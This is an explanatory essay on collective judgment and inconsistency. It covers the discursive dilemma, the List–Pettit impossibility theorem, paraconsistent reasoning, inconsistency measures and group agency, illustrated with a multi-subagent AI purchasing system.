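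If a group has at least two members and its agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q", no procedure can meet all four conditions. To prove this for three members, suppose one accepts both p and q, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q.

| | p | q | p and q | not-(p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
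| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

1. By universal domain, the procedure must give a result for these judgments.
2. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. Since p, q and not-(p and q) each have two, the group must accept all three or reject all three.
3. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which contradicts not-(p and q).
4. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the negation. Closure then requires it to accept p, which it has rejected.

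The proof doesn't depend on majority rule, so it also covers procedures that require two-thirds support or unanimity. It extends to any larger odd number of members if the extra members are added in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both p and q and the other accepting neither. For an even number, List and Pettit construct a case in which "p and q" has as many supporters as its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

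The same argument works for the purchasing system. If all three subagents agree that the deliveries are reliable, the rule makes approval equivalent to "p and q". As long as the system accepts whatever all its subagents accept, it faces the choice in step 2.

The theorem requires closure only for the questions on the agenda, whereas Cherniak thought no human could achieve it for all their beliefs. A collective could sometimes fall short of closure on its agenda and still be minimally rational. The theorem shows that a procedure meeting the other conditions must fail for some combination of members' judgments, but not how often that combination will occur.

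### How often majorities are inconsistent

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the probability of inconsistency for majority voting on two premises and a conclusion that is true if and only if both premises are. A member can accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. List assumes that the probability of each position is the same for every member, that members judge independently, and that they all accept the rule linking the premises to the conclusion and apply it consistently.

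With three members and four equally likely positions, the majority is inconsistent only if one member accepts both premises, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. There are six ways to assign these positions to the members, each with a probability of (1/4)³, so the probability of an inconsistent majority is 6/64, or about 9%. The table below shows some of List's other results, rounded to whole percentages. Each column heading gives the probabilities that a member accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, and neither.

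| Members | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 26, 25, 25, 24 | 49, 20, 20, 11 | 51, 20, 20, 9 | 33, 33, 33, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| 11 | 22% | 24% | 36% | 34% | 62% |
| 101 | 25% | 34% | 58% | 42% | Over 99% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 54% | 74% | 26% | Nearly 100% |

In a very large group, the share of members in each position will be close to its probability. If most members are likely to accept each premise but fewer than half are likely to accept both, an inconsistency becomes almost certain as the group grows. This is why the columns for 49% and 51% end so far apart, even though the difference hardly matters in a group of three.

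List also considers members who are more often right than wrong. Suppose both premises are true and each member judges them independently, with the same chance of being right about each. If that chance is above 50% but below about 71% (the square root of one half), the probability of an inconsistency approaches 1 as the group grows, because most members will accept each premise but fewer than half will accept both. The 71% limit rises to about 79% for three premises and 93% for ten. If any premise is false, the probability approaches 0.

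Under these assumptions, the purchasing system is fairly likely to be inconsistent even with three subagents. Suppose the supplier passes all three tests and each subagent is right about each test 70% of the time. The majority is then right about any one test with probability 0.784, and right about all three in 0.784³, or about 48%, of cases. This includes the 27% of cases in which at least two subagents accept all three premises and therefore vote to approve. In the remaining 21% of cases, the majority accepts every premise but votes against approval.

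These figures depend heavily on judgments being independent across both premises and members. List notes that the inconsistency disappears if each member is right about either all the premises or none of them. Subagents that run on the same model and read the same documents would probably share many mistakes, which would violate independence between members. If they shared all their mistakes, the majority's judgments would be the same as any one subagent's.

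There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study of three environmental propositions in a 1990 Californian referendum, which found that fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the combination that won. A vote on the combination as a whole would presumably have failed, but none was held, so the result wasn't itself an inconsistency. In the published version of his analysis, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List (2005) still concludes that collective inconsistency is likely under plausible conditions.

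### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

The subagents can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on p, q and r, then applying the rule to the results to decide whether to approve the supplier. This gives up systematicity, because votes on approval no longer count. In the example, the system would approve a supplier that every subagent thinks it should reject.

The system could instead vote only on approval. It would then reject the supplier, in line with all three subagents, but have no official view about the finances, security or deliveries, so it couldn't tell the supplier which test it had failed. If another part of the system later needed a result for each test and the coordinator recorded the majority's answers, the inconsistency would return.

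Which procedure is more accurate depends on the supplier. If three subagents are each right about each test 70% of the time, and their judgments are independent, the chances of a correct decision are as follows:

| Supplier | Deciding by premises | Deciding by conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three tests | 48% | 27% |
| Fails one test | 87% | 94% |

Deciding by premises makes the system more likely to approve any supplier, good or bad. List shows that with two premises, this procedure becomes almost certain to reach the right decision as the number of members grows, provided members are right about each premise more often than not. Deciding by conclusion becomes almost certain to reject a supplier that passes both tests if members are right about each test less than 71% of the time, because most of them will wrongly think it fails at least one.

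Following work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, List distinguishes reaching the right decision from reaching it for the right reasons. A group might correctly reject a supplier with weak security because it wrongly thinks the supplier's finances are unsound. If the goal is to be right for the right reasons, deciding by premises is never worse than voting directly on the conclusion. The distinction matters for a system that stores its reasons, since it may later use the false claim about the finances in another decision.

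Deciding by premises also requires the group to agree on which propositions are the premises, and logic doesn't settle this. As List and Pettit point out, one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A subagent might have strong evidence that the company shouldn't approve the supplier and infer that the supplier must have failed one of the tests.

In *Why Change the Subject?*, Szigeti (2014) reports a related warning from Pettit that a group may have evidence against the conclusion that follows from its premises. Szigeti doubts that this applies to a committee whose criteria are each necessary and jointly sufficient, because evidence about anything beyond the criteria would change the terms of the decision. But evidence about the criteria alone can create the problem. Suppose an auditor reliably reports that the supplier failed exactly one of the three tests, without saying which. If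 nothing else favours one test over another, the supplier has a two-thirds chance of having passed each test and no chance of having passed all three. A group that accepted each premise because it was probably true would approve the supplier despite conclusive evidence that it had failed a test.

### Letting earlier judgments bind later ones

Groups often consider connected questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, when it considers whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises bear on the answer.

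*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) analyses a rule for such cases called priority to the past. The group considers one proposition at a time. If its earlier judgments entail an answer, it accepts that answer regardless of how its members would vote. Otherwise it follows the vote. The resulting judgments are always consistent, but they can depend on the order in which the group considers the propositions.

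In the purchasing system, any four of the majority's five judgments entail that the fifth is false. The system therefore follows the vote on the first four questions and overrides it on the last.

| Question considered last | What the system concludes | Subagents who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company approve the supplier? | It should | All three |
| Are the deliveries reliable? | They are not | Two |
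| Is the security adequate? | It is not | Two |
| Are the finances sound? | They are not | Two |
| Is the approval rule in force? | It is not | All three |

The subagents have the same evidence and opinions in every row. If the system considers the rule last, it rejects the rule although all three subagents accept it. List proves that a group using priority to the past can reach contradictory results in different orders if and only if the judgments it starts from are inconsistent. Here the majority's judgments are inconsistent, although each subagent's own judgments are consistent.

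Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore influence the answer. Members can also gain by misreporting their views. If the system considers the three tests before approval, subagent 1 can prevent an approval it opposes by voting against the finances, even though it thinks they are sound. Even if subagents never vote tactically, the order still matters when it depends on something as arbitrary as which documents arrived first.

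Priority to the past can also override new evidence. Suppose the system has accepted the rule, decided against the supplier, and accepted that its finances are sound and its security is adequate. A complete delivery record then shows that every order came on time, and all three subagents accept that the deliveries are reliable. The earlier judgments entail that they are not, so the system keeps its attitudes consistent by ignoring the evidence and recording the deliveries as unreliable.

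A rule that gave priority to the present judgment would accept the delivery record and revise something older, but the system would have to choose what. If it withdrew the decision against the supplier, two of the three subagents would still vote against approval. The group could also take a provisional vote and let members decide which judgment to give up, as in Pettit's straw-vote procedure.

List suggests that binding later judgments to earlier ones makes most sense when a group must follow precedent, would lose credibility by changing its mind, or would find that reversing a decision costs too much. These are good reasons to stand by a contract with a supplier, but much weaker reasons to keep recording that its deliveries are late.

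### Leaving questions open and other ways out

A group can also avoid inconsistency by accepting only what nearly everyone accepts. List and Pettit report that for k propositions (counting each proposition and its negation as one), requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough. Fewer than one in k members then reject any given proposition the group accepts. Even if different members reject each one, at least one member must accept them all. Since that member is consistent, the propositions the group accepts are consistent too.

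The purchasing system has five propositions, so each would need support from more than 80% of the subagents, which means all three. The system would then accept the rule and the decision against the supplier, and leave the three tests open. This may well be the most sensible record of what the subagents agree on, since they all think the supplier fails a test but disagree about which one. But the threshold rises with the number of propositions, reaching 98% for 50. List and Pettit think most groups that required such wide agreement couldn't get anything done.

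Majority voting also gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question. The three subagents can't be lined up this way, because each is the only one to reject one of the tests, so whichever stood in the middle would say no to a test that the members on both sides accept. Discussion might bring a group's views into this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

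A group could also let one member decide everything. In the purchasing system, the coordinator could ignore the votes and record its own judgments, which would be consistent as long as the coordinator is. This gives up anonymity, and with it any benefit from asking three subagents rather than one.

### Do the theorem's conditions describe real groups?

In *Accounting for groups* (*Synthese*, 2021), Alexander and Morley compared the theorem's conditions with the workings of the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules that over a hundred countries have adopted. The study draws on interviews from 2009 to 2016 with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. They found that each condition sometimes failed to hold.

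Two people had chosen the board's first 14 members, looking for people who thought alike, so some combinations of views were unlikely. The members still split into two camps over whether companies should value what they own and owe at current market prices. The advocates of market prices came to dominate discussions, partly through force of personality and partly because more of them were native English speakers. Some members also influenced the staff who drafted the proposals, and even wrote text for the staff to insert. This violated anonymity, the requirement that all members' views count equally.

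Systematicity failed when votes depended on matters outside the proposal. In 1995, the board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards if it wanted the international organisation of stock-market regulators to endorse them. To save time, it copied most of an American standard on financial instruments and approved it with little discussion of the details. Members were voting to keep their organisation relevant, whatever they thought of the standard's individual parts.

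The board's published standards were also inconsistent. The board withdrew a proposed revision of one standard because the revision's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's conceptual framework, even though another of its standards already used a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the difficulty of working out what many pages of regulation imply. Cherniak expected this kind of inconsistency in any believer with a large memory, and it can arise without a discursive dilemma.

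Alexander and Morley mainly argue against List and Pettit's later use of the theorem to support the view that group agents have a kind of autonomy from their members. They reply that the beliefs, motives and limitations of individuals can explain the board's behaviour, even where systematicity fails. They also question whether groups ought to meet all the conditions. For instance, a company's board has good reason to give its finance director's opinion extra weight on financial matters.

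The theorem is only that the conditions can't all hold together, so none of this refutes it. The study covered one board, through interviewees who recommended each other, so it can't show how common such failures are. But it is a reason not to assume that a real group's inconsistencies come from how it counts votes.

The theorem may apply more directly to a program than to a group of people, because social pressure and vote trading don't influence the coordinator in the purchasing system. If its code counts each subagent's vote equally and decides every question by majority, it satisfies anonymity and systematicity exactly, and it will record inconsistent judgments whenever the votes fall as they did for this supplier.

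## How can contradictions be contained, and can their amount be measured?

The majority's judgments in the purchasing system amount to four claims: that the supplier passes each of the three tests (p, q and r), and that it doesn't pass all of them, not-(p and q and r). A coordinator that has recorded these claims may have to place orders before anyone finds out which one is wrong. Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, quotes the computer scientist Arnon Avron, who points out that an information store with several sources may contain contradictions, that restoring consistency reliably can take time, and that the store has to keep working in the meantime.

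Classical logic doesn't help during that time, because it lets every statement follow from a contradiction, a property called explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls a consequence relation paraconsistent if it lacks this property. A relation that allowed no inferences at all would qualify, so the difficulty is to block explosion and still draw the conclusions one needs.

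### Separate fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis asks what is true according to a body of information, such as a person's beliefs, a data bank or an encyclopedia. He wants everything it explicitly states to count as true according to it, along with some of what follows from those statements. He also wants it to be able to contain at least some contradictions without everything counting as true according to it.

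His mistaken beliefs about the street and the railway show how this can work. He believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because his beliefs had split into two overlapping fragments. One contained the direction of the street, the other contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the claim that the two were parallel. He used different fragments in different situations and never used both at once. When he finally put them together, he immediately changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

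Lewis is inclined to allow all of classical logic within a fragment. Inferences from several premises become unsafe, even the step from "p" and "q" to "p and q", because the premises may come from fragments that disagree. Inferences from a single premise remain safe. Even the inference from "p and not-p" to anything at all does no harm, because no fragment contains that premise.

Suppose the process that places orders in the purchasing system reads only the three test results, while the process that sets payment terms reads only the overall verdict against the supplier. The first orders parts and the second asks for a guarantee. Robert Stalnaker defended the rationality of such behaviour in 1984, in a passage that Elga and Rayo (2021) quote in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. He held that all of a person's actions may be rational if a coherent picture of the world guides each of them,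 even if no single picture guides them all. The weakness is that some decisions need both fragments. For example, neither process has all the claims relevant to deciding whether to renew the contract.

Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of choice. They represent an agent by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent set of probabilities. The agent should do whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for that situation. In their example, someone is trying to think of an English word that ends in "mt". She would use "dreamt" correctly in an essay, but she can't recall it when solving a crossword. Her table therefore needs one row for when the word is on her mind and another for when it isn't.

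The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also finds fragmentation promising. When he overlooks an easy checkmate, he says, his problem is access rather than ignorance. Stored records can pose the same problem. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with one that lists the same entries by number. Both contain the same information, but only the second lets a reader quickly look up who has a given number. Their access tables describe what information is available for which purpose, but not how it becomes available, so they could describe a program as well as a person.

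With enough fragments, though, any behaviour can look coherent. If every decision has its own row, the table only lists what the agent does. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They don't offer a formula for how fine the rows should be.

Hoek objects that an agent might switch fragments within five minutes, so knowing which beliefs guide it now doesn't tell us which will guide it later. One could require every pair of fragments to be consistent with each other, which would at least rule out explicit contradictions. Hoek considers this ad hoc and asks why one should stop at two. The four-claim store shows that this requirement would still allow tacit inconsistencies. If one fragment contains p and q, another contains r, and a third contains the verdict that the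 supplier doesn't pass all three tests, any two are consistent but all three together are not.

His objection is strongest when nothing observable determines the switch. If orders always depend on one fragment and payment terms on the other, an observer who knows this can predict both. Elga and Rayo also hold that ordinary agents must often follow trains of thought that make their views more unified, rather than simply stay fragmented.

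### What every consistent part supports

Lewis's fragments depend on how someone uses their beliefs. Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises*, instead divide the claims by logic alone, using maximal consistent subsets. Such a subset is consistent, but adding any of the remaining claims would make it inconsistent. The four-claim store has four of these subsets.

| Claim left out | Claims that remain | What they imply about the supplier |
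|---|---|---|
| not-(p and q and r) | p, q, r | It passes all three tests |
| r | p, q, not-(p and q and r) | It fails only on deliveries |
| q | p, r, not-(p and q and r) | It fails only on security |
| p | q, r, not-(p and q and r) | It fails only on finances |

Rescher and Manor call a conclusion a weak consequence if it follows from at least one of these subsets, and an inevitable consequence if it follows from all of them. They find weak consequence too broad, because weak consequences can contradict each other. Here both p and not-p are weak consequences, since p follows from the first three rows and not-p follows from the last.

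They find the second method too narrow. "At least two of p, q and r are true" holds in all four rows, but the method keeps none of the original claims, because each is false in one row. The purchasing system could infer that the supplier passed at least two tests but couldn't decide whether to approve it. From {p, not-p}, the method yields nothing about p except what is true by logic alone. It does keep every claim in the store that plays no part in a conflict, since such a claim belongs to every maximal consistent subset.

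Lewis mentions a similar option, in which a sentence counts as true according to a body of information only if it is true according to every fragment. He notes that some explicit claims would then no longer count as true.

Between the two extremes, Rescher and Manor propose using only the subsets that some criterion prefers. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, also draws conclusions from preferred subsets. When several premises tie as the least preferred, he considers leaving out each one. Suppose the purchasing system trusts the audited accounts and the overall verdict most, and the reports on security and deliveries equally but less. There are then two preferred subsets, one without q and one without r. The system can conclude that the finances are sound and that the supplier fails exactly one of the other two tests. This is enough to reject the supplier,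 but the conclusion depends on a ranking of the premises that logic can't supply.

A more permissive rule accepts a conclusion if some maximal consistent subset supports it and none supports its negation. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, calls this the Argued relation and says that its conclusions never include both a statement and its negation. These conclusions can still be tacitly inconsistent, unlike the inevitable consequences, which are always consistent.

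These methods can also take a lot of computation. If a store contains both "the finances are sound" and "the finances are not sound" for each of 50 suppliers, it has 2⁵⁰ maximal consistent subsets, or about a million billion. As with truth tables, a program can avoid this by treating unconnected suppliers separately.

### Belnap's four values

In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a question-answering computer whose sources might contradict each other. The computer keeps all its claims together and records, for each basic statement, whether its sources have said that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. "Both" means that the computer has received conflicting reports, not that the world contains a contradiction.

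The usual rules for combining statements apply, except that being told true and being told false are treated separately. A negation is told true if the original statement is told false, and told false if the original is told true. An "and" statement is told true if both sides are, and told false if either side is. An "or" statement is told true if either side is, and told false if both sides are.

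Suppose one subagent reports p, another reports not-p, and none reports anything about s, the statement that every supplier in the world is bankrupt.

| Statement | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| not-p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| p and not-p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| s | No | No | Neither |
| p or s | Yes | No | True |

The classical proof of explosion infers s from "p or s" and "not-p". In the table, both premises are told true but s is not, so the proof fails. Being told not-p doesn't rule out p, because the computer has also been told p.

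The drawback is that this form of inference becomes invalid on every subject, even where all the sources agree. If the computer is told that a shipment is in Leeds or London, and that it isn't in London, it can't conclude in Belnap's logic that the shipment is in Leeds. The approval rule has the same problem if "if p, q and r, then a" means "not-(p and q and r), or a". The computer then can't infer from p, q, r and this rule that the company should approve the supplier.

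A programmer could restore some of these inferences by allowing them whenever the relevant statements don't have the value Both. The computer would then have to withdraw a conclusion if a new report changed the value of one of those statements to Both.

Under Belnap's logic, the computer keeps all four claims in the four-claim store and can combine p, q and r into "p and q and r". This statement has the value Both, since the store also contains the verdict that it is false. At least one of the three tests must then have the value Both, but nothing determines which. Lewis argues that these rules don't describe a fragmented body of information, in which p and not-p can each be true without their conjunction being true. He adds that Belnap didn't suggest that people handle contradictions as his computer does.

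Four values are not always enough for a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes several of Belnap's computers reporting to a server. If one reports that a statement is only true and another reports that it is both true and false, the server needs a way to record that combination, and four values allow 16 combinations. The coordinator in the purchasing system would face the same problem if its subagents reported their own conflicts to it.

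Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a similar program that gets its information from a language model. The program prompts the model to try to verify a statement and, separately, to try to refute it. The model could not verify "America was discovered in 1492", because people had reached America earlier, and could not refute it, because the statement made sense from a European perspective. On questions from two factual benchmarks, this method raised a standard accuracy score by about 6 percentage points compared with asking a single question. The program also judged fewer statements, because it abstained when the model's answers conflicted or the model was uncertain.

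In a test on medication safety, the program was given 228 statements and inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, some involving dangerous errors, such as the inference that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions didn't spread to the rest of the store. The demonstration was small, and some of the model's inconsistency never reached the logic, because the model might answer the same question differently each time and the program permanently stores only the majority answer from several tries.

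### Three measures that disagree

A measure of inconsistency could show whether a store of claims is getting better or worse while a system works around its contradictions. The simplest measure counts minimal inconsistent subsets, which are inconsistent sets of claims that become consistent when any one claim is removed.

Raymond Jennings and Peter Schotch proposed a second measure of inconsistency, the least number of consistent parts that together cover the whole set of claims. Makaś (2017) describes it in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*. Kevin Knight proposed a third in 2002, the highest probability that one can give to every claim at once.

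For {p, not-p}, Knight's measure is 1/2, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. In the four-claim store, at least one claim must be false, so the probabilities of falsehood add up to at least 1, and some claim has at least a 1/4 chance of being false. If the four rows in the table of maximal consistent subsets are equally likely, each claim has a probability of exactly 3/4, so Knight's measure for the store is 3/4. List and Pettit's supermajority rule works for the same reason, with shares of the members in place of probabilities.

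The table below adds some other cases. A consistent set of ordinary claims would score 0, 1 and 1.

| Claims in the store | Minimal inconsistent subsets | Fewest consistent parts | Knight's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, not-p | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| p, q, r, not-(p and q and r) | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Three credit ratings for one supplier, of which only one can be right | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Sound and unsound finances for each of ten suppliers | 10 | 2 | 1/2 |
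| Approvals of 20 suppliers, and a rule that the company may approve at most ten | 167,960 | 2 | 2/3 |

The measures give different results because they measure different things. Counting minimal inconsistent subsets shows how many combinations of claims conflict. In the last row, any 11 approvals conflict with the rule, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 suppliers from 20. Yet removing the rule would resolve every conflict, so a large count doesn't mean that a store needs many corrections. In the row above, the count is only 10, but the system would have to remove at least 10 claims.

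The number of consistent parts needed to divide up the store shows how many separate points of view it contains. Ten disputes about ten suppliers need only two parts, since one can contain all the favourable claims and the other all the unfavourable ones. In a collective, this number can't exceed the number of members if each member is consistent and each stored claim has at least one member who accepts it, because each member's judgments then provide one part.

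Schotch and Jennings also used this number to define a form of inference called forcing. A conclusion follows if every division of the claims into the minimum number of consistent parts has at least one part that entails it. Any division of the four-claim store into two parts keeps at least two of p, q and r together, so "at least two of p, q and r are true" follows. Each original claim also follows, because every division puts it in some part. "P and q" does not follow, because a division can put p and q in different parts.

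Knight's measure shows how much one must lower one's confidence in the claims to hold them all consistently. It distinguishes a contradiction between two claims from one that arises only when many claims are combined, whereas the other two measures give the first two rows the same scores. But Knight's measure doesn't distinguish one disputed supplier from ten.

### An inconsistency that may be reasonable

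Cherniak thought that people with many beliefs may reasonably accept that some of them are false. David Makinson had described a similar case in 1965, now known as the preface paradox. An author has carefully checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She knows that books like hers usually contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of the statements is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, but it is hard to say which she should give up.

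Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the preface is probably right that the book contains a mistake. With 500 such claims, the chance of no mistakes is below 1%, so the author has better grounds for the preface than for any single claim.

The 100 claims and the preface form one minimal inconsistent subset, and two consistent parts cover them, so they get the same scores as {p, not-p}. Knight's measure is 100/101, or about 99%, by the same argument as for the four-claim store. At least one of the 101 claims must be false, and spreading the falsehood evenly gives each a 1/101 chance of being false. Knight's measure best reflects how mild this inconsistency is, but it doesn't measure the author's own confidence. Given the figures above, she should be only 63% confident that the 100-claim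 book contains a mistake.

The preface also makes a problem with inevitable consequences more obvious. Each of the 101 maximal consistent subsets leaves out one claim, and the most that follows from all of them is that at least 99 of the book's 100 claims are true. A reader using this method couldn't accept any particular claim from the book, even though each has a probability of 99%. The conclusion the reader could accept has a probability of only about 74%.

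A system may still need to account for such an inconsistency. Someone who looks up one claim in the book has a 99% chance of getting a correct answer, but a plan that fails if any of the 100 claims is false will probably fail. The author can reasonably believe each claim, but she shouldn't act as if she were equally certain that all of them are true.

A person's degrees of confidence can be coherent even though her yes-or-no beliefs are inconsistent. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that some people with incoherent degrees of confidence are closer to coherence than others. One way to measure their incoherence is by the distance from their degrees of confidence to the nearest set of coherent probabilities.

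For example, suppose someone is 70% confident in p and 50% confident in not-p. If she pays in proportion to her confidence, she will pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if p is true, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if p is false. Whether p is true or false, she gets back one dollar and loses 20 cents. The nearest coherent probabilities are 60% and 40%. If she moves halfway there, to 65% and 45%, her guaranteed loss falls to 10 cents.

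She also becomes more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between her confidence in each statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

| Confidence in p and not-p | Guaranteed loss | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% | 20 cents | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 65%, 45% | 10 cents | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60%, 40% | None | 0.32 | 0.72 |

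This supports Staffel's view that people who can't be fully coherent can still benefit from becoming less incoherent. The benefit to accuracy depends on how they do it. Confidence of 20% in p and 80% in not-p is also coherent, but if p is true its inaccuracy is 1.28, much higher than when she started.

### Could a number mark the threshold?

Adding consistent claims about unrelated subjects to a store doesn't change its score on Knight's measure. A store containing only p and not-p scores 1/2, and so does a store that also contains 10,000 accurate, consistent claims about other subjects. If a score of 1/2 meant that a system had no beliefs, neither system would have any. The first may well have none, but the second seems to fall short on only one subject. The other two measures also give both stores the same scores.

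Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of claims would distinguish the two stores. But the system could improve its score by recording trivial facts, such as the number of letters in each supplier's name, without getting better at reasoning or choosing suppliers.

The scores also depend on how the system writes down its claims. Salhi (2025), in *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling*, discusses a store with three entries: "p and q", "not-p and r", and "not-q or not-r". Its only minimal inconsistent subset contains the first two entries, which disagree about p. Counting these subsets therefore misses a second conflict, between the third entry and the q and r in the first two. Splitting the first two entries into their parts raises the count from one to two, although the claims are the same.

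Knight's measure can change in this way too. If the purchasing system records p, q and r as a single entry, "p and q and r", the measure for the four-claim store falls from 3/4 to 1/2, even though the supplier and the evidence have not changed.

Salhi looks within individual entries and allows that each appearance of a basic statement may or may not mean the same as the others. His example is two medical laboratories that use different thresholds for a high temperature. If a patient's temperature is 39°C, a laboratory with a threshold of 39°C would report it as high and one with a threshold of 40°C would not. Their records would look contradictory even though the laboratories don't disagree about the patient. Two subagents that apply different standards of "adequate security" could also appear to contradict each other, so someone has to settle what the claims mean before counting contradictions.

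Even with an agreed way of counting, the measures don't show what a contradiction affects. A dispute about one supplier's accounts gets the same scores as a dispute about the approval rule. The measures also leave out conflicts that involve attitudes other than belief. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Beyond Belief*, call a set of attitudes consistent if one could make it fully rational by adding further attitudes and removing none. If rationality forbids circular preferences, the purchasing manager who has them is inconsistent by this definition, even if her beliefs about the suppliers are consistent.

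Two systems could also store the same claims and use them differently. One might keep a disputed claim out of every decision until someone has checked it, while the other might act on p and then on not-p. Any measure that depends only on the stored claims must give both the same score. Since Cherniak's minimum concerns what an agent would infer and do, no such score can determine whether a system meets it.

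A more informative figure would be the share of decisions that depend on which maximal consistent subset one uses. If the purchasing system has 50 suppliers, an isolated contradiction about one of them would change at most one approval decision, while a contradiction about the approval rule could change all 50. This figure would measure how far a contradiction could spread if nothing contained it, and comparing it with the system's actual decisions would show how well the system contained it. But it would still count a large contract and an order for paper clips equally, so someone would have to choose how much weight to give each.

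## When does an inconsistent collective still count as one agent?

Philip Pettit describes an academic journal whose three editors decide its policies by majority vote. Early in the year they consider promising subscribers that the price won't rise for five years. Later they consider letting outside reviewers decide which articles to publish, and finally treating technical articles, which cost more to produce, on equal terms with other articles. The three policies conflict because, if the reviewers recommend many technical articles, the journal has to publish them all, and a fixed subscription price may not cover the cost. Each editor is consistent, and each opposes a different one of the three policies.

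| | Freeze the price | Be bound by reviewers | Treat technical articles equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Editor 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editor 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is the discursive dilemma again, with policies in place of judgments about a supplier. Pettit (2007), in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency*, holds that any agent needs a modicum of rationality. Yet he counts the committee as an agent even if it keeps all three policies, because it can recognise the standard it is breaking. If a subscriber asked how the journal would pay for the extra articles, the committee could see that this was a fair objection to its own policies.

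A system can therefore show the rationality Pettit requires either by behaving consistently or by acknowledging an inconsistency when someone challenges it. His table-top robot can do only the first, which it does without any idea of what consistency is. If it persistently represented cylinders as both upright and fallen, it would have no other way to show that rationality.

Acknowledging a conflict seems too easy a test on its own, though. The editors could admit the conflict at every meeting for ten years, and each time renew the price promise and accept more technical articles. Their admissions would not help an observer predict what the journal will do. Cherniak requires a believer to eliminate some of its inconsistencies, and a committee that never eliminated any would fail this condition however freely it admitted them. Pettit's verdict is more convincing if the committee usually drops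 a policy when it finds a conflict with another, and the three policies are an exception. The committee is then like a weak-willed person who usually does what he knows he ought to do, but fails to do it this time.

How often a group can fail in this way and still count as an agent is an open question. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit requires agents to perform reliably but declines to say how reliable they must be.

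### Agency as the best explanation

Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's intentional stance to organisations. On her view, a group is an agent if treating it as a rational agent reliably explains and predicts what it does. In *Groups as Agents*, she argues that certain groups meet this standard and also deserve to be held morally accountable.

An observer who took this approach to the journal could predict its behavior well for a long time. She could use the price promise to predict the price on renewal notices, and the review policy to predict which articles will appear. She would have trouble only when money ran short, because the policies would then imply both that the price will stay the same and that the journal will print articles it can't afford. She would have to learn more about the committee to know which policy it would break. On an interpretivist view, the inconsistency reduces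 the committee's agency only slightly as long as such occasions are rare.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) argues from two premises. We can't make sense of what certain organised collectives do without ascribing agency to them, and if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists explain firms as rational profit-maximisers, and List suggests that a firm may fit this description better than any human being does. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, or to workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

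List thinks a group can still be an agent when its members disagree about its aims and struggle for power over it for years, as long as we need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. He is discussing disagreement among members, which needn't make the group's own attitudes contradictory, but his test can also be applied to contradictory policies. The journal still counts as an agent under this test if we need to refer to its beliefs and goals to explain most of what it does.

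The two accounts can have different implications for a group in disarray. Interpretivists hold that a group stops being an agent when nobody can interpret it. List treats interpretability only as evidence of agency, so on his view such a group may still be an agent. For example, a company in the middle of a botched merger might have beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, even though nobody outside it could tell what it would do next.

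List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware instead of electronics. But he notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. The purchasing system is like a group in that it consists of subagents, as the committee consists of editors, but its human designers are not part of it.

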